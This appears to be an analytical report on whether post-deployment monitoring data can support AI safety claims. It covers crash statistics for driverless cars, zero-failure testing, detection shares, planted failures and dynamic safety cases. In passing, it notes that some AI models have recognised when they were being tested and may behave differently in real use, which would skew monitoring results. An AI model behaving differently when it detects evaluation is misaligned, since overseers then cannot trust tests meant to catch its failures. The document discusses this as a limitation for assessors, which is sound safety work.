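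Five participants said that the safety standards their companies used gave little suitable guidance. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, helps engineers work out how many hardware faults per hour are acceptable. For software, it sets out a development process but gives no failure rates. This makes sense for ordinary code, which behaves the same way each time, but a model that is right 99.9% of the time is more like a component with a failure rate. The interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, so the complaint may be partly out of date.

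Companies often rest the safety case on the monitor alone because they cannot show that the model is safe. One engineer thought this was a mistake and that the safety case should rest on both. The engineer has a point, because moving the safety claim to the monitor does not make it easier to prove if nobody knows what the monitor should check.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and company contacts chose whom the researchers could talk to. But the interviewees knew that errors could kill and worked under formal standards, and they still struggled with thresholds and missing definitions, much as engineers in advertising and banking did.

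### Counting crashes

A driverless car's record does not depend on its monitors in the same way, because a crash leaves a damaged vehicle and often a second driver, a police officer, an insurer or a hospital that knows about it. A company could hide an injury crash only if everyone else involved kept quiet. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and it publishes data from the reports.

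Developers can also compare their driverless cars' crash rate per mile with that of human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the latest such comparison. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Chance is unlikely to explain the reduction over this many miles. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. They would have 1,080 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave about 194. With this many crashes, the measured reduction would usually vary by chance only between about 80% and 85%.

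The human baseline is less certain. Police never hear about many minor crashes between human drivers, so analysts usually raise the human figure to account for them. If the true human rate were two crashes per million miles instead of four, the same 194 crashes would mean a reduction of only 64%. The baseline also has to match the kinds of road the cars drive on, since city streets have more crashes per mile than freeways.

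Waymo produced the analysis and has an interest in the result. Outsiders can check its crash count against the reports to NHTSA, but they depend more on the company for the number of miles. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers and also found far fewer for Waymo, though Waymo employees co-wrote the study. This evidence is not fully independent, but it is much stronger than anything available for hospital models, because a critic can dispute the baseline, recalculate the result and see how much it changes.

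The comparison covers injuries and provides little evidence about deaths. In the United States, a little over one person dies on the roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average driving would involve only about three deaths. That is too few to establish how much safer the cars are in the worst crashes.

### Into the roadworks

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit and barred its driverless cars from freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". One car had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country for the second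 time that year.

Waymo says that none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't add to its injury crash count. The 82% figure and the freeway ban are therefore compatible, because a car that rarely crashes can still do something that could kill a road crew.

An average over all roads can also hide a problem on one kind of road. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas. Suppose that 27 million of the 270 million miles were on freeways, and that the driverless cars had 54 injury crashes there, twice the 27 that human drivers would have had. If the cars had 140 on all other roads, the overall reduction would still be 82%. There is no sign that this happened, but the overall figure could not rule it out.

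The construction-zone incidents came to light partly because they happened in public, where other road users can film a car and police officers can see it ignore them. To turn a handful of incidents into a rate and compare it with human drivers' rate, an assessor would need to know how many closures the cars met and how often human drivers make the same mistake. A critic could also object that a freeway ban would lead to more deaths if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more. That objection depends on the cars being safer on freeways, which a figure for all roads does not establish. The department was also right not to wait until enough workers had been injured to provide statistically convincing evidence.

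### Visible harm, a duty to report and a known amount of use

Crash records are strong evidence because outsiders can see the harm, companies have to report it, and the number of miles driven is known. Reporting to the FDA's database is also required, but outsiders cannot see the harm and the number of uses is unknown. The database contains little information about wrong predictions. Stricter reporting rules would not help much, because doctors cannot report an error they cannot tell from a score that was wrong by chance.

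Hospitals could make better use of data they already hold. They know how many predictions a model has made, and their records often show what happened next, but nobody is required to compare the two. One informaticist interviewed by Owens and colleagues suggested copying hospital laboratories. These laboratories must appoint a director responsible for testing and oversight, and inspectors visit them. The laboratory rules also require local checks of an approved test, even if it worked well at the hospital that developed it.

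Acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right, as when a lender rejects an applicant. If doctors prevent some of the cases of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that a model predicts, its correct warnings will look like false alarms. Patients whom the model rated as low risk are a better test, because the rating gave doctors no reason to treat them differently. A hospital that recorded what share of them developed sepsis each month would have a usable record of the model's most dangerous errors.

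## What a record without failures proves when some failures go unseen

A company that has run a system many times without recording a failure can calculate an upper limit on how often the system fails. The standard calculation assumes that every failure would have been recorded. If only some failures are recorded, the limit rises in proportion, doubling if half are missed. The record sets no useful limit if nobody can say what share of failures is recorded.

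### The rule of three

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their bills. The failure that worries the company most is a leak, in which the assistant shows one customer another customer's personal details. In its first year the assistant handles 300,000 conversations, and the company's records contain no leak. (The company and its numbers are illustrative.)

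Let *p* be the chance that a conversation contains a leak and *n* the number of conversations. If *p* is the same in every conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance of a year without leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An assessor looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. At that rate the company should expect three leaks a year, and about one year in twenty would have none.

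The assessor can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1 in 100,000, because a higher rate would have produced an empty record less than 5% of the time. The probability that the assistant is this safe need not be 95%, since it also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

Engineers call this method zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes it as well established, particularly for specialised products that are expensive to test. Its main drawback is that it requires many trials when the acceptable failure rate is very low. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet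 of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that their death rate was 20% lower than human drivers'. They got about 5 billion miles, or 11 billion for an 80% chance that the test would detect the improvement. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million mile figure, which comes from the exact formula.

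*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion about airliners, for which a common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The paper showed that an observer with no earlier opinion who sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Better statistical methods would not help much, because there is too little evidence.

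One solution they discuss is to avoid needing such reliable software, for instance by adding separate safety mechanisms. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time never assumed that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support that figure. A year of ordinary use without a failure could also support the electricity company's claim of 1 in 100,000, provided the record is complete.

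### Failures that never reach the record

Let *q* be the detection share, the fraction of real failures that reach the record. A conversation then adds a leak to the record with probability *pq*, and the chance of an empty record is (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The same steps as before give a limit of 3/(*nq*) on *p*.

A leak has to pass several steps to reach the record, and *q* is the product of the shares that pass each one:

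| Step | Illustrative share of leaks |
|---|---|
| The monitor covers the conversation | 0.5 |
| The monitor raises an alarm | 0.8 |
| An engineer investigates the alarm | 0.1 |
| The engineer recognises the leak and records it | 0.9 |
| All four steps (*q*) | 0.036 |

Each share applies only to leaks that have passed the steps above it. With these values, 300,000 conversations provide as much evidence as 10,800 perfectly observed ones. The limit becomes 1 in 3,600, about 28 times weaker than before. At that rate the assistant would leak about 83 times a year, and the company would expect to record only three of them.

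The least certain value in the table is the 0.1. Engineers in the interview studies described ignoring most of their alerts, but a team that ignores 90% of its alerts doesn't necessarily miss 90% of its real failures, because engineers choose which alerts to open. Suppose the monitor raises 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real, and engineers open 100. If they choose at random, they will open about one of the real ones. If they know the system well enough to pick out eight, the share is 0.8 instead of 0.1, *q* rises to 0.288 and the limit improves to about 1 in 29,000. They could also do worse than chance if alerts about leaks look like a familiar false alarm, because they may then open none of them. The assessor therefore has to find out what happens to real failures, not just how many alerts are ignored.

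An empty record limits only the product of *p* and *q*. The following combinations all leave a 5% chance of a year without a recorded leak:

| Leak rate (*p*) | Detection share (*q*) | Leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001 | 3,000 |

An assessor who cannot rule out a detection share of 0.001 therefore cannot rule out 3,000 leaks a year. Running the assistant for ten years without a detected leak would not solve the problem, because 3,000 leaks a year with a detection share of 0.0001 would fit that record equally well.

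Even events that leave visible damage often go unrecorded. Kalra and Paddock compare the reported rate of road injuries in the United States, 77 per 100 million miles, with an estimated true rate of 103. For crashes, the reported rate is 190 and the estimated true rate is 382. The detection share is therefore about 0.75 for injuries and 0.5 for crashes. It is probably much lower for a chatbot's wrong answers, which leave no visible damage.

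*The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* (Ammann, Brilliant and Knight, 1992) showed that the usual calculation gives too much confidence when testers miss some failures. It found that testing can still support very low limits on the failure rate, but that confidence in those limits may have a ceiling. If an assessor is 90% confident that *q* is at least 0.036, more conversations without a recorded leak will keep lowering the limit on *p*, but they can't remove the 10% doubt about *q*, on which the calculation depends. Ammann and colleagues thought the assumptions needed to remove such a ceiling were unlikely to hold in practice. They concluded that this kind of testing is probably useful only where nobody needs very high confidence.

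### Planting failures

The most direct way to measure *q* is to cause failures on purpose and count how many reach the record. The electricity company could set up test accounts for invented customers and make the assistant reveal their addresses in 30 conversations, without telling the engineers who handle the alarms.

Suppose all 30 leaks end up in the incident database. The lowest plausible *q* is the value at which this would happen only 5% of the time, so *q*^30 = 0.05 and *q* is about 0.90. The limit on the leak rate is then about 1 in 90,000, nearly as good as with perfect recording. Because the limits on *q* and *p* each carry a 5% risk of error, the combined result has only about 90% confidence. Allowing a 2.5% risk for each restores 95% confidence and raises the limit on the leak rate to about 1 in 72,000.

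A company with poor detection learns much less from the same test, so it has to plant many more leaks to get a useful limit. If the true *q* were 0.036, the company would typically find one of the 30 planted leaks. The 95% lower limit on *q* would then be about 0.0017, and the upper limit on the leak rate would be about 1 in 170. If the company planted 300 leaks and found 11, the lower limit on *q* would be about 0.02, and the upper limit on the leak rate would be about 1 in 2,000.

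These results hold only if planted failures are as hard to detect as natural ones. Engineers tend to plant failures they have already thought of, and they have probably built monitors for those. Suppose half of the natural leaks show a stranger's full address, which the monitor always catches, and the other half show a neighbour's meter reading, which it never catches. If the company plants only addresses, the monitor will catch 30 out of 30, and the company will conclude that *q* is at least 0.90 when *q* is actually 0.5.

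The result also depends on where the planted failures enter. If the company puts all of them in conversations that the monitor covers, the test skips the first step in the table and the result will be about twice the true *q*. If the company adds false entries directly to the list of alarms, it tests only the engineers. Staff who know that a test is under way may also open alarms they would otherwise have ignored.

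### Comparing two reviewers

For failures that are more common than leaks, such as quoting the wrong tariff, the company can estimate how many it misses without planting any. Two reviewers separately read the same sample of conversations. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including 6 that the first also found.

The second reviewer found 6 of the 20 errors the first reviewer found, or 30%. If the second reviewer also found 30% of all errors, then the 15 errors on that reviewer's list are 30% of the total, which must be about 50. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different errors, so they probably missed about 21, and their joint detection share is 29/50, or 58%. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

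The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The estimated total would have been 75 if the two lists had shared four errors, and 33 if they had shared nine.

A more serious problem is that reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. Suppose the sample contains 100 errors. Twenty are easy, and each reviewer finds 80% of them. The other 80 are hard, and each reviewer finds 5%. Each will find about 20 errors, and about 13 of them will be on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 20/13, or about 31, less than a third of the true number. The lists overlap heavily because both reviewers find most of the easy errors and miss nearly all the hard ones, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

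Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Two language models used as reviewers could easily miss the same failures for this reason.

Dividing the work between reviewers causes the opposite mistake. If one concentrates on tariffs and the other on payment dates, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. The method also leaves out any error that neither reviewer could recognise, such as a neighbour's meter reading that looks just like the customer's own.

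If two reviewers find no leaks, there is no overlap from which to estimate *q*. The company would have to measure *q* on tariff errors and assume that it also applies to leaks. Leaks may be easier to notice because they are more shocking, or harder because reviewers rarely see one.

### Updates and repairs

The 300,000 conversations form a single record only if the assistant stayed the same all year. If the company changed the model or its instructions every month, the latest version has had at most 25,000 conversations. The limit on that version's leak rate is about 1 in 8,300 with perfect recording and 1 in 300 with a *q* of 0.036. The full year's record still gives a limit on the average leak rate of the twelve versions, but future customers will talk only to the latest one. If the company updated the assistant every day, each version would have about 820 conversations and a limit of 1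 in 270, even with perfect recording.

An update meant to improve a system can make it worse. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do, and that running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a repair. They cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) applied models of improving reliability to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. They warn that such models extend a past trend, so if the latest update had sharply raised the failure rate, the models would not reflect it until the next failure.

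*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence to come from the same version of the software. It describes evidence from earlier versions of a machine learning component as probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough to know what an update has changed.

Starting again from zero after every update seems excessive, since a new greeting shouldn't invalidate a year of evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a compromise that uses partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after a change are related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar idea to changes in driving conditions, such as when a car tested in autumn and winter continues into spring and summer. If the assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old,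 the earlier record reduces the amount of new evidence required. For the electricity company, a good reason might be that an update didn't touch the code that controls access to accounts. A better average score for the new model would be a poor reason, because it is weak evidence about rare leaks.

Restarting the count can even be too lenient if a failure prompted the update. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, discuss a team that wants to show a 99% chance that the next 46 uses will succeed. If the team treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start, it needs 4,602 uses without a failure. If the program fails on its 1,000th use, a team that repairs it and restarts the count would finish after 5,602 uses in total. A more cautious team, following a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, would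 keep the failure in the record, assume the repair changed nothing and continue to 9,229 uses.

### Late reports and changing use

Recent conversations count for less if leaks take time to discover. Suppose the company learns of leaks only when the affected customers complain, which can take three months. The latest 75,000 conversations provide almost no evidence yet. The other 225,000 give a limit of 1 in 75,000 if customers eventually report every leak.

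Monthly updates make this delay much more damaging. By the time all the complaints about one version have arrived, the company has released several newer ones. No conversation with the current version is ever old enough to count, so the company always relies on the assumption that the new version is no worse than its predecessors.

The calculation also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones. Suppose 1% of last year's conversations, or 3,000, were about accounts shared by several people. The company then launches a family tariff, and that proportion rises to 20%. Last year's record of no leaks is compatible with a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 for shared accounts and no leaks elsewhere, because that would also have produced an average of three leaks. With the new mix of customers, the overall rate would be 1 in 5,000, which is 20 times the original limit, although the assistant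 has not changed. An assessor can account for this by calculating a separate limit for each important kind of use. The limit for shared accounts would have been 1 in 1,000 from the start, and the company would have known that it had little evidence about them.

Conversations may also not be independent. If 30,000 customers each talked to the assistant ten times, and a leak depends mainly on how a customer's account is set up, each customer's ten conversations are close to one trial repeated. The record then supports a limit of about 1 in 10,000 accounts. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, under some weak starting assumptions, a longer run without failures eventually lowers a cautious assessor's confidence. This is because an unreliable system can go a long time without failing if easy conditions persist, so a very long run may suggest that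 the conditions have been easy.

### Using evidence from before release

Kalra and Paddock calculate their 275 million miles without using what engineers know about the cars before the first mile. In practice, an assessor already has design documents, test results and experience with similar systems. Zhao and colleagues argue that this evidence can greatly reduce the number of miles required.

In Bayesian inference, an assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. Few assessors can justify a probability for every rate, so in conservative Bayesian inference assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend. The method then uses the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs.

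Suppose the electricity company has a separate program that blocks access to every account except the customer's own. After studying it, the assessor is 90% sure that the leak rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 100,000. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 100,000. After 75,000 conversations, the better assistant would have an empty record about 99% of the time and the worse one about 47% of the time. The probability that the company has the better one is then

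(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47) = 0.95

so 75,000 conversations are enough, a quarter of the original 300,000. An assessor who began only 10% sure would need about 520,000.

Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern for cars. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million, far more than Kalra and Paddock's figure.

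Most of the confidence in the example comes from the assessor's initial opinion. The record raises it only from 90% to 95%, so the 90% needs a solid basis. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a developer's past successes can justify. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and the assessor had no opinion about it before, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But "success" here means a leak rate of at most 1 in 10 million, and showing that for a single earlier assistant would take 30 million conversations without a leak.

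Zhao and colleagues offer a better answer by basing the prior belief on a simple safety mechanism that engineers can check by conventional methods. This works well for the program that blocks access to other accounts, but less well for bad advice, which no simple program can recognise. Zhao and colleagues concede that nobody has yet found a way to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from driverless cars.

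Assessors who start with a neutral opinion to try to avoid the problem may make a strong assumption without realising it. In the example of the next 46 uses, treating all failure rates as equally likely led to a requirement of 4,602 successes. When Salako and Muhammad kept only three broad features of that starting point and took the least favourable case, the requirement rose to about 47,000.

How cautious the method is also depends on how much detail the record contains. A vague record can lead to a more optimistic conclusion than a detailed one, even though the method is designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that can fail in two ways, by intervening when a car is safe or by missing a danger. If the record contains no failures, it makes no difference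 whether it would have distinguished the two kinds, but after one failure the difference can be enormous. In one example, an assessor who knows which kind occurred needs about a thousand times as many further successes to regain confidence as one who knows only that the monitor failed. The better-informed assessor has to consider that a good monitor might almost never fail in that way, which would make even one such failure a very bad sign.

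Salako and Muhammad did not model wrongly labelled or partly unobserved events, so an assessor still has to correct for missed failures. With a *q* of 0.036, even an assessor with the strong prior belief would need about 2.1 million conversations from the electricity company, or seven years of use, instead of 75,000. If the company's engineers opened 80% of the real alarms instead of 10%, the assessor would need about 260,000 conversations, fewer than the company already has.

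## Operating data as evidence in a safety case

Operating data can overturn a safety claim more easily than support one. A confirmed failure is evidence against the claim even if the company missed many others, but a year without recorded failures supports it only if the company has measured what share of failures it would have recorded. Few teams in the studies had tried to measure this. Engineers in aviation and self-driving cars have found ways to connect operating data to a safety case, but automating the connection can make weak data look strong.

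### What a company learns only after release

A safety case written before release depends partly on predictions about who will use the system and what they will ask it to do. Only real use can fully test these predictions. Rao and colleagues add that developers run most pre-release evaluations in controlled settings, and that an AI system may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use.

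*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) lists several things that can invalidate a safety case after release: complex software, frequent updates, unforeseen changes in the environment, and rare situations the designers did not think of. A manufacturer that notices such a problem early can send a software update to its whole fleet before an accident happens.

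Operating data can show that a risk is growing even when nothing has gone wrong yet. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects measurements to a system's safety architecture, the barriers between a hazard and an accident. Suppose the electricity company's assistant from the previous section requests a stranger's record in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and the program that controls access wrongly grants 1% of these requests. The expected leak rate is then 1 in 100,000 conversations.

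After an update, the assistant makes such requests ten times as often. If the program still wrongly grants 1% of them, the leak rate is now 1 in 10,000. The company may not have recorded any leaks, but it can see almost at once that blocked requests have risen from about 6 a week to nearly 60. The new estimate still depends on the 1% figure, which the company can't check from blocked requests because they don't include the ones the program wrongly grants.

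### From a measurement to a claim

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, Denney, Pai and Habli divide the upkeep of a safety case into four activities. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor those points, analyse the data and respond to what they find, aiming to act before an accident happens.

UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL (2023), covers how companies build and evaluate a safety argument for autonomous vehicles. It requires them to use safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, each attached to a particular claim in the safety case. A metric qualifies only if somebody has written down which claim is in doubt when the metric crosses its limit. Some indicators measure the vehicle's behaviour, such as how often it brakes too late. Others test an assumption, such as how often pedestrians step into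 the road.

Suppose the electricity company claims that the assistant leaks personal details in no more than 1 in 50,000 conversations. Its evidence is a year of 300,000 conversations without a leak, of which 3,000 were about accounts shared by several people. Assume for now that the company would have recorded every leak. As the previous section showed, the leak rate for shared accounts could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The claim therefore holds only while shared accounts make up at most 2% of conversations, since 2% of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 50,000. The company can use this share as an indicator:

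1. Before release, an engineer writes the 2% limit into the safety case, with the reason for it and the name of the person who has to act if the share exceeds it.
2. A program calculates the share every week. A daily figure would exceed 2% by chance about twice a year, but a weekly one practically never would.
3. The company launches a family tariff and the share rises to 20%. The responsible person first checks that the figure is right and that nobody has changed how the system labels accounts.
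4. If the figure is right, that person marks the assumption as false and the leak claim as unsupported. On the old evidence, the leak rate could now be 1 in 5,000.
5. Engineers find the other claims that depend on this one, such as the claim that staff don't need to read the assistant's answers before customers do.
6. A manager with the authority to stop the service decides what to do in the meantime. Staff might answer all questions about shared accounts themselves.
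7. Engineers test the assistant on shared accounts and revise the argument, and a reviewer approves it before the assistant takes these questions again.

The company has never recorded a leak, but it reviews the claim because the evidence for it no longer matches how customers use the assistant.

The hardest step in updating a safety case is often finding the claims that depend on the one that changed. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change requires many others, and engineers have to find them in badly structured documents. Standards require companies to revise their safety cases but give little advice on how. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* proposes dividing the case into connected modules, which makes it easier to see how far a change reaches.

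In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues listed when and how developers should update safety cases for frontier AI as an open research problem. Two months later, *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposed a partly automated system for making these updates, based on UL 4600's indicators. Its example is a safety case about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. A claim that a model lacks this ability can become false without any change to the model, for instance if users connect it to better tools, so regular updates are at least as important for such claims as for claims about a car's brakes.

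### How weak data can look strong

A sceptic could still object that an indicator is only as reliable as the work that produces it. Suppose the electricity company uses the number of confirmed leaks per month as an indicator, with a limit of one. Its engineers open only a tenth of the monitor's alarms. If they get busier and open none, the number of confirmed leaks falls to zero. A program that updates the safety case automatically would then mark the claim as supported every month, making the case look current even though the company has stopped checking for leaks.

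The limits have the same weakness. Engineers told Shankar and colleagues that nobody knew how to set alert thresholds, and a tired team has good reason to choose one that rarely triggers an alert. If the company copies that threshold into its safety case, it will be using a number chosen to reduce interruptions as the boundary between safe and unsafe operation.

*Safety Performance Indicators*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly warns that in industrial safety a badly chosen indicator wastes effort, draws attention away from real dangers and leaves managers driven by numbers. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A review panel later concluded that the company had a false sense of safety because it had concentrated more on personal safety than on the safety of the refining process. A drop in slips and falls is little evidence that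 the risk of an explosion has also dropped.

Safety cases in general are also open to doubt. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) point out in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified them with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. If people tend to look for evidence that their system is safe, a steady supply of favourable data could strengthen that tendency.

The sceptic is right about the danger, but the alternative is a safety case that nobody updates, which would have missed the family tariff. Two rules would remove much of the problem. A company should treat missing data and unopened alarms as a crossed limit, so that neglect triggers a review. It should also test the monitoring itself, for example by planting leaks and measuring the share that reach the incident database. If the engineers stopped opening alarms, that share would fall to zero and the evidence would no longer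 support the leak claim.

### Six conditions for operating data

An assessor should count a good operating record in a claim's favour only if the data meet six conditions. The data have to cover the same users and uses as the claim, since monitoring only English conversations provides no evidence about Spanish ones. The measure has to be tied to the harm in question, which usually rules out response times and customer satisfaction. The company has to know roughly what share of failures it detects. Engineers have to investigate alerts and write down what they found. The data have to come from the version the company claims is safe, or the company needs a good reason to believe later updates left the risk unchanged. Finally, someone with nothing to lose from reporting failures should be able to report them, or at least check the reports.

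| Condition | What the studies found | Do ordinary records meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A third of the practitioners surveyed by Zimelewicz and colleagues thought that fewer than 20% of deployed projects had monitored models | Often not |
| Measure tied to harm | All 156 serious incidents studied by Ranganathan and colleagues involved an error code | For outages, yes; for wrong answers, rarely |
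| Known detection share | Two agent teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues had experts check random samples of trusted outputs; incident databases alone cannot supply the share | Rarely |
| Response to alerts | One team described to Shankar and colleagues ignored most alerts; 17 of 19 builders interviewed by Van der Maden and colleagues had trouble turning results into improvements | Doubtful |
| Matching version | Some teams retrain every day; 47% of respondents to a VentureBeat survey said their company had replaced a live system's model within a year | Only with an argument about what changed |
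| Independent reporting | Developers did the testing as a side task in 19 of the 27 start-ups in *AlphaEval*; police and insurers also know about car crashes | Rarely, except on the roads |

Ordinary records can still support some claims. A cloud company that automatically checks every server has good evidence of how often its service is down, but those records would not support a claim that the service's answers are correct. Driverless cars' crash records meet most of the conditions, though they don't cover dangerous driving that ends without a crash.

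Two of the conditions can be difficult to meet at once, because measuring a detection share takes time and the company may have replaced the model by the time it has finished. But the detection share depends largely on the monitor and the people who respond to it. If these stay the same and the new model fails in similar ways, an earlier measurement is still useful. The number of failure-free conversations carries over to a new model less easily, because it depends directly on how often the model fails.

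### Defeating a claim and supporting one

The electricity company's claim of at most 1 leak in 50,000 conversations allows an average of 6 leaks a year. At that rate, the company would have 11 or more leaks in fewer than 5% of years. Eleven confirmed leaks in a year are therefore enough to reject the claim with 95% confidence. The assessor doesn't need to know the detection share, because any leaks missing from the record would only raise the true rate.

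An empty record is much harder to use. If the detection share is *q*, a year without a recorded leak gives an upper limit of 3/(300,000 × *q*), which is low enough for the claim only if *q* is at least 0.5. To show with 95% confidence that *q* is that high, the company could plant 30 leaks, of which at least 20 would have to reach the record. The combined confidence is then about 90%. Without this test or another estimate of *q*, the assessor can't tell whether a year without recorded leaks supports the claim.

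A single failure refutes an absolute claim. If the safety case includes the claim that the access program never releases another customer's record, one confirmed release refutes it, and every argument that relied on it needs a review. One release does not refute a claim that allows for six a year, but it can still undermine the argument for that claim if the investigation finds a route to customer records that nobody had considered.

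Someone has to confirm a failure before it can defeat a claim in the safety case, because monitors also raise false alarms. A useful record of a leak would include the conversation, the version of the assistant, the account settings and the time, so that an engineer who doubts the leak can try to reproduce it. A customer's complaint that "the bot knew my neighbour's name" is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't yet defeat the claim.

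This asymmetry can discourage companies from looking for leaks. If eleven recorded leaks can make a safety case fail and an empty database causes no problems, a manager has a reason to keep the database empty. The remedy is to give no credit for an empty record unless the company has tested how well it detects leaks. A company that finds four leaks with a detection share of 0.9 then has a better case than one that finds none and has never tested its detection, because the first probably had four or five leaks and the second could have had hundreds.

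### Do studies of ordinary companies apply?

Most of the studies cover commercial teams that predict clicks, score payments or run chatbots. A company that develops the most capable models or builds aircraft could object that its teams are larger, better trained and more worried about accidents. This is a fair objection to applying the studies' frequencies to such companies. For example, one recommender team's habit of ignoring most alerts is no basis for estimating how many alerts an AI laboratory ignores.

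The objection is weaker when applied to the causes. A wrong answer that looks reasonable triggers no error message at any company, however careful its staff are. Every company has to wait for outcomes that take months to appear, and a new model can behave differently from the old one wherever it is used. Well-funded companies have run into the same problems. Google's teams rarely compared training features with live ones, and Anthropic's evaluations missed a decline that users noticed. Engineers of safety-critical systems have also struggled to decide what their monitors should check.

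Frontier models also pose two problems that a fraud detector doesn't. People use them for so many purposes that it is hard to list the important kinds of failure, let alone plant examples of each. If a model can recognise a test, it may behave differently in a planted scenario than in a real one, and the measured detection share would then be too high.

A frontier developer can therefore reject the numbers from advertising and banking, but doing so only removes a reason to think its own data are poor. To use those data in a safety case, the developer still has to show that they meet the six conditions.

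### What laws and standards require

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Under the legal definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, with effort that should be in proportion to the risks. The data may come from the organisations that use the system, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation.

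The duty has little effect so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including those that determine which systems count as high-risk. It did not postpone Article 72. But a European Commission presentation in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), written when the delay was still a proposal, explained that such duties have no practical effect while no system legally counts as high-risk.

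| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The Act becomes generally applicable, but Article 72 has no practical effect yet |
| September 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules begin for uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services |
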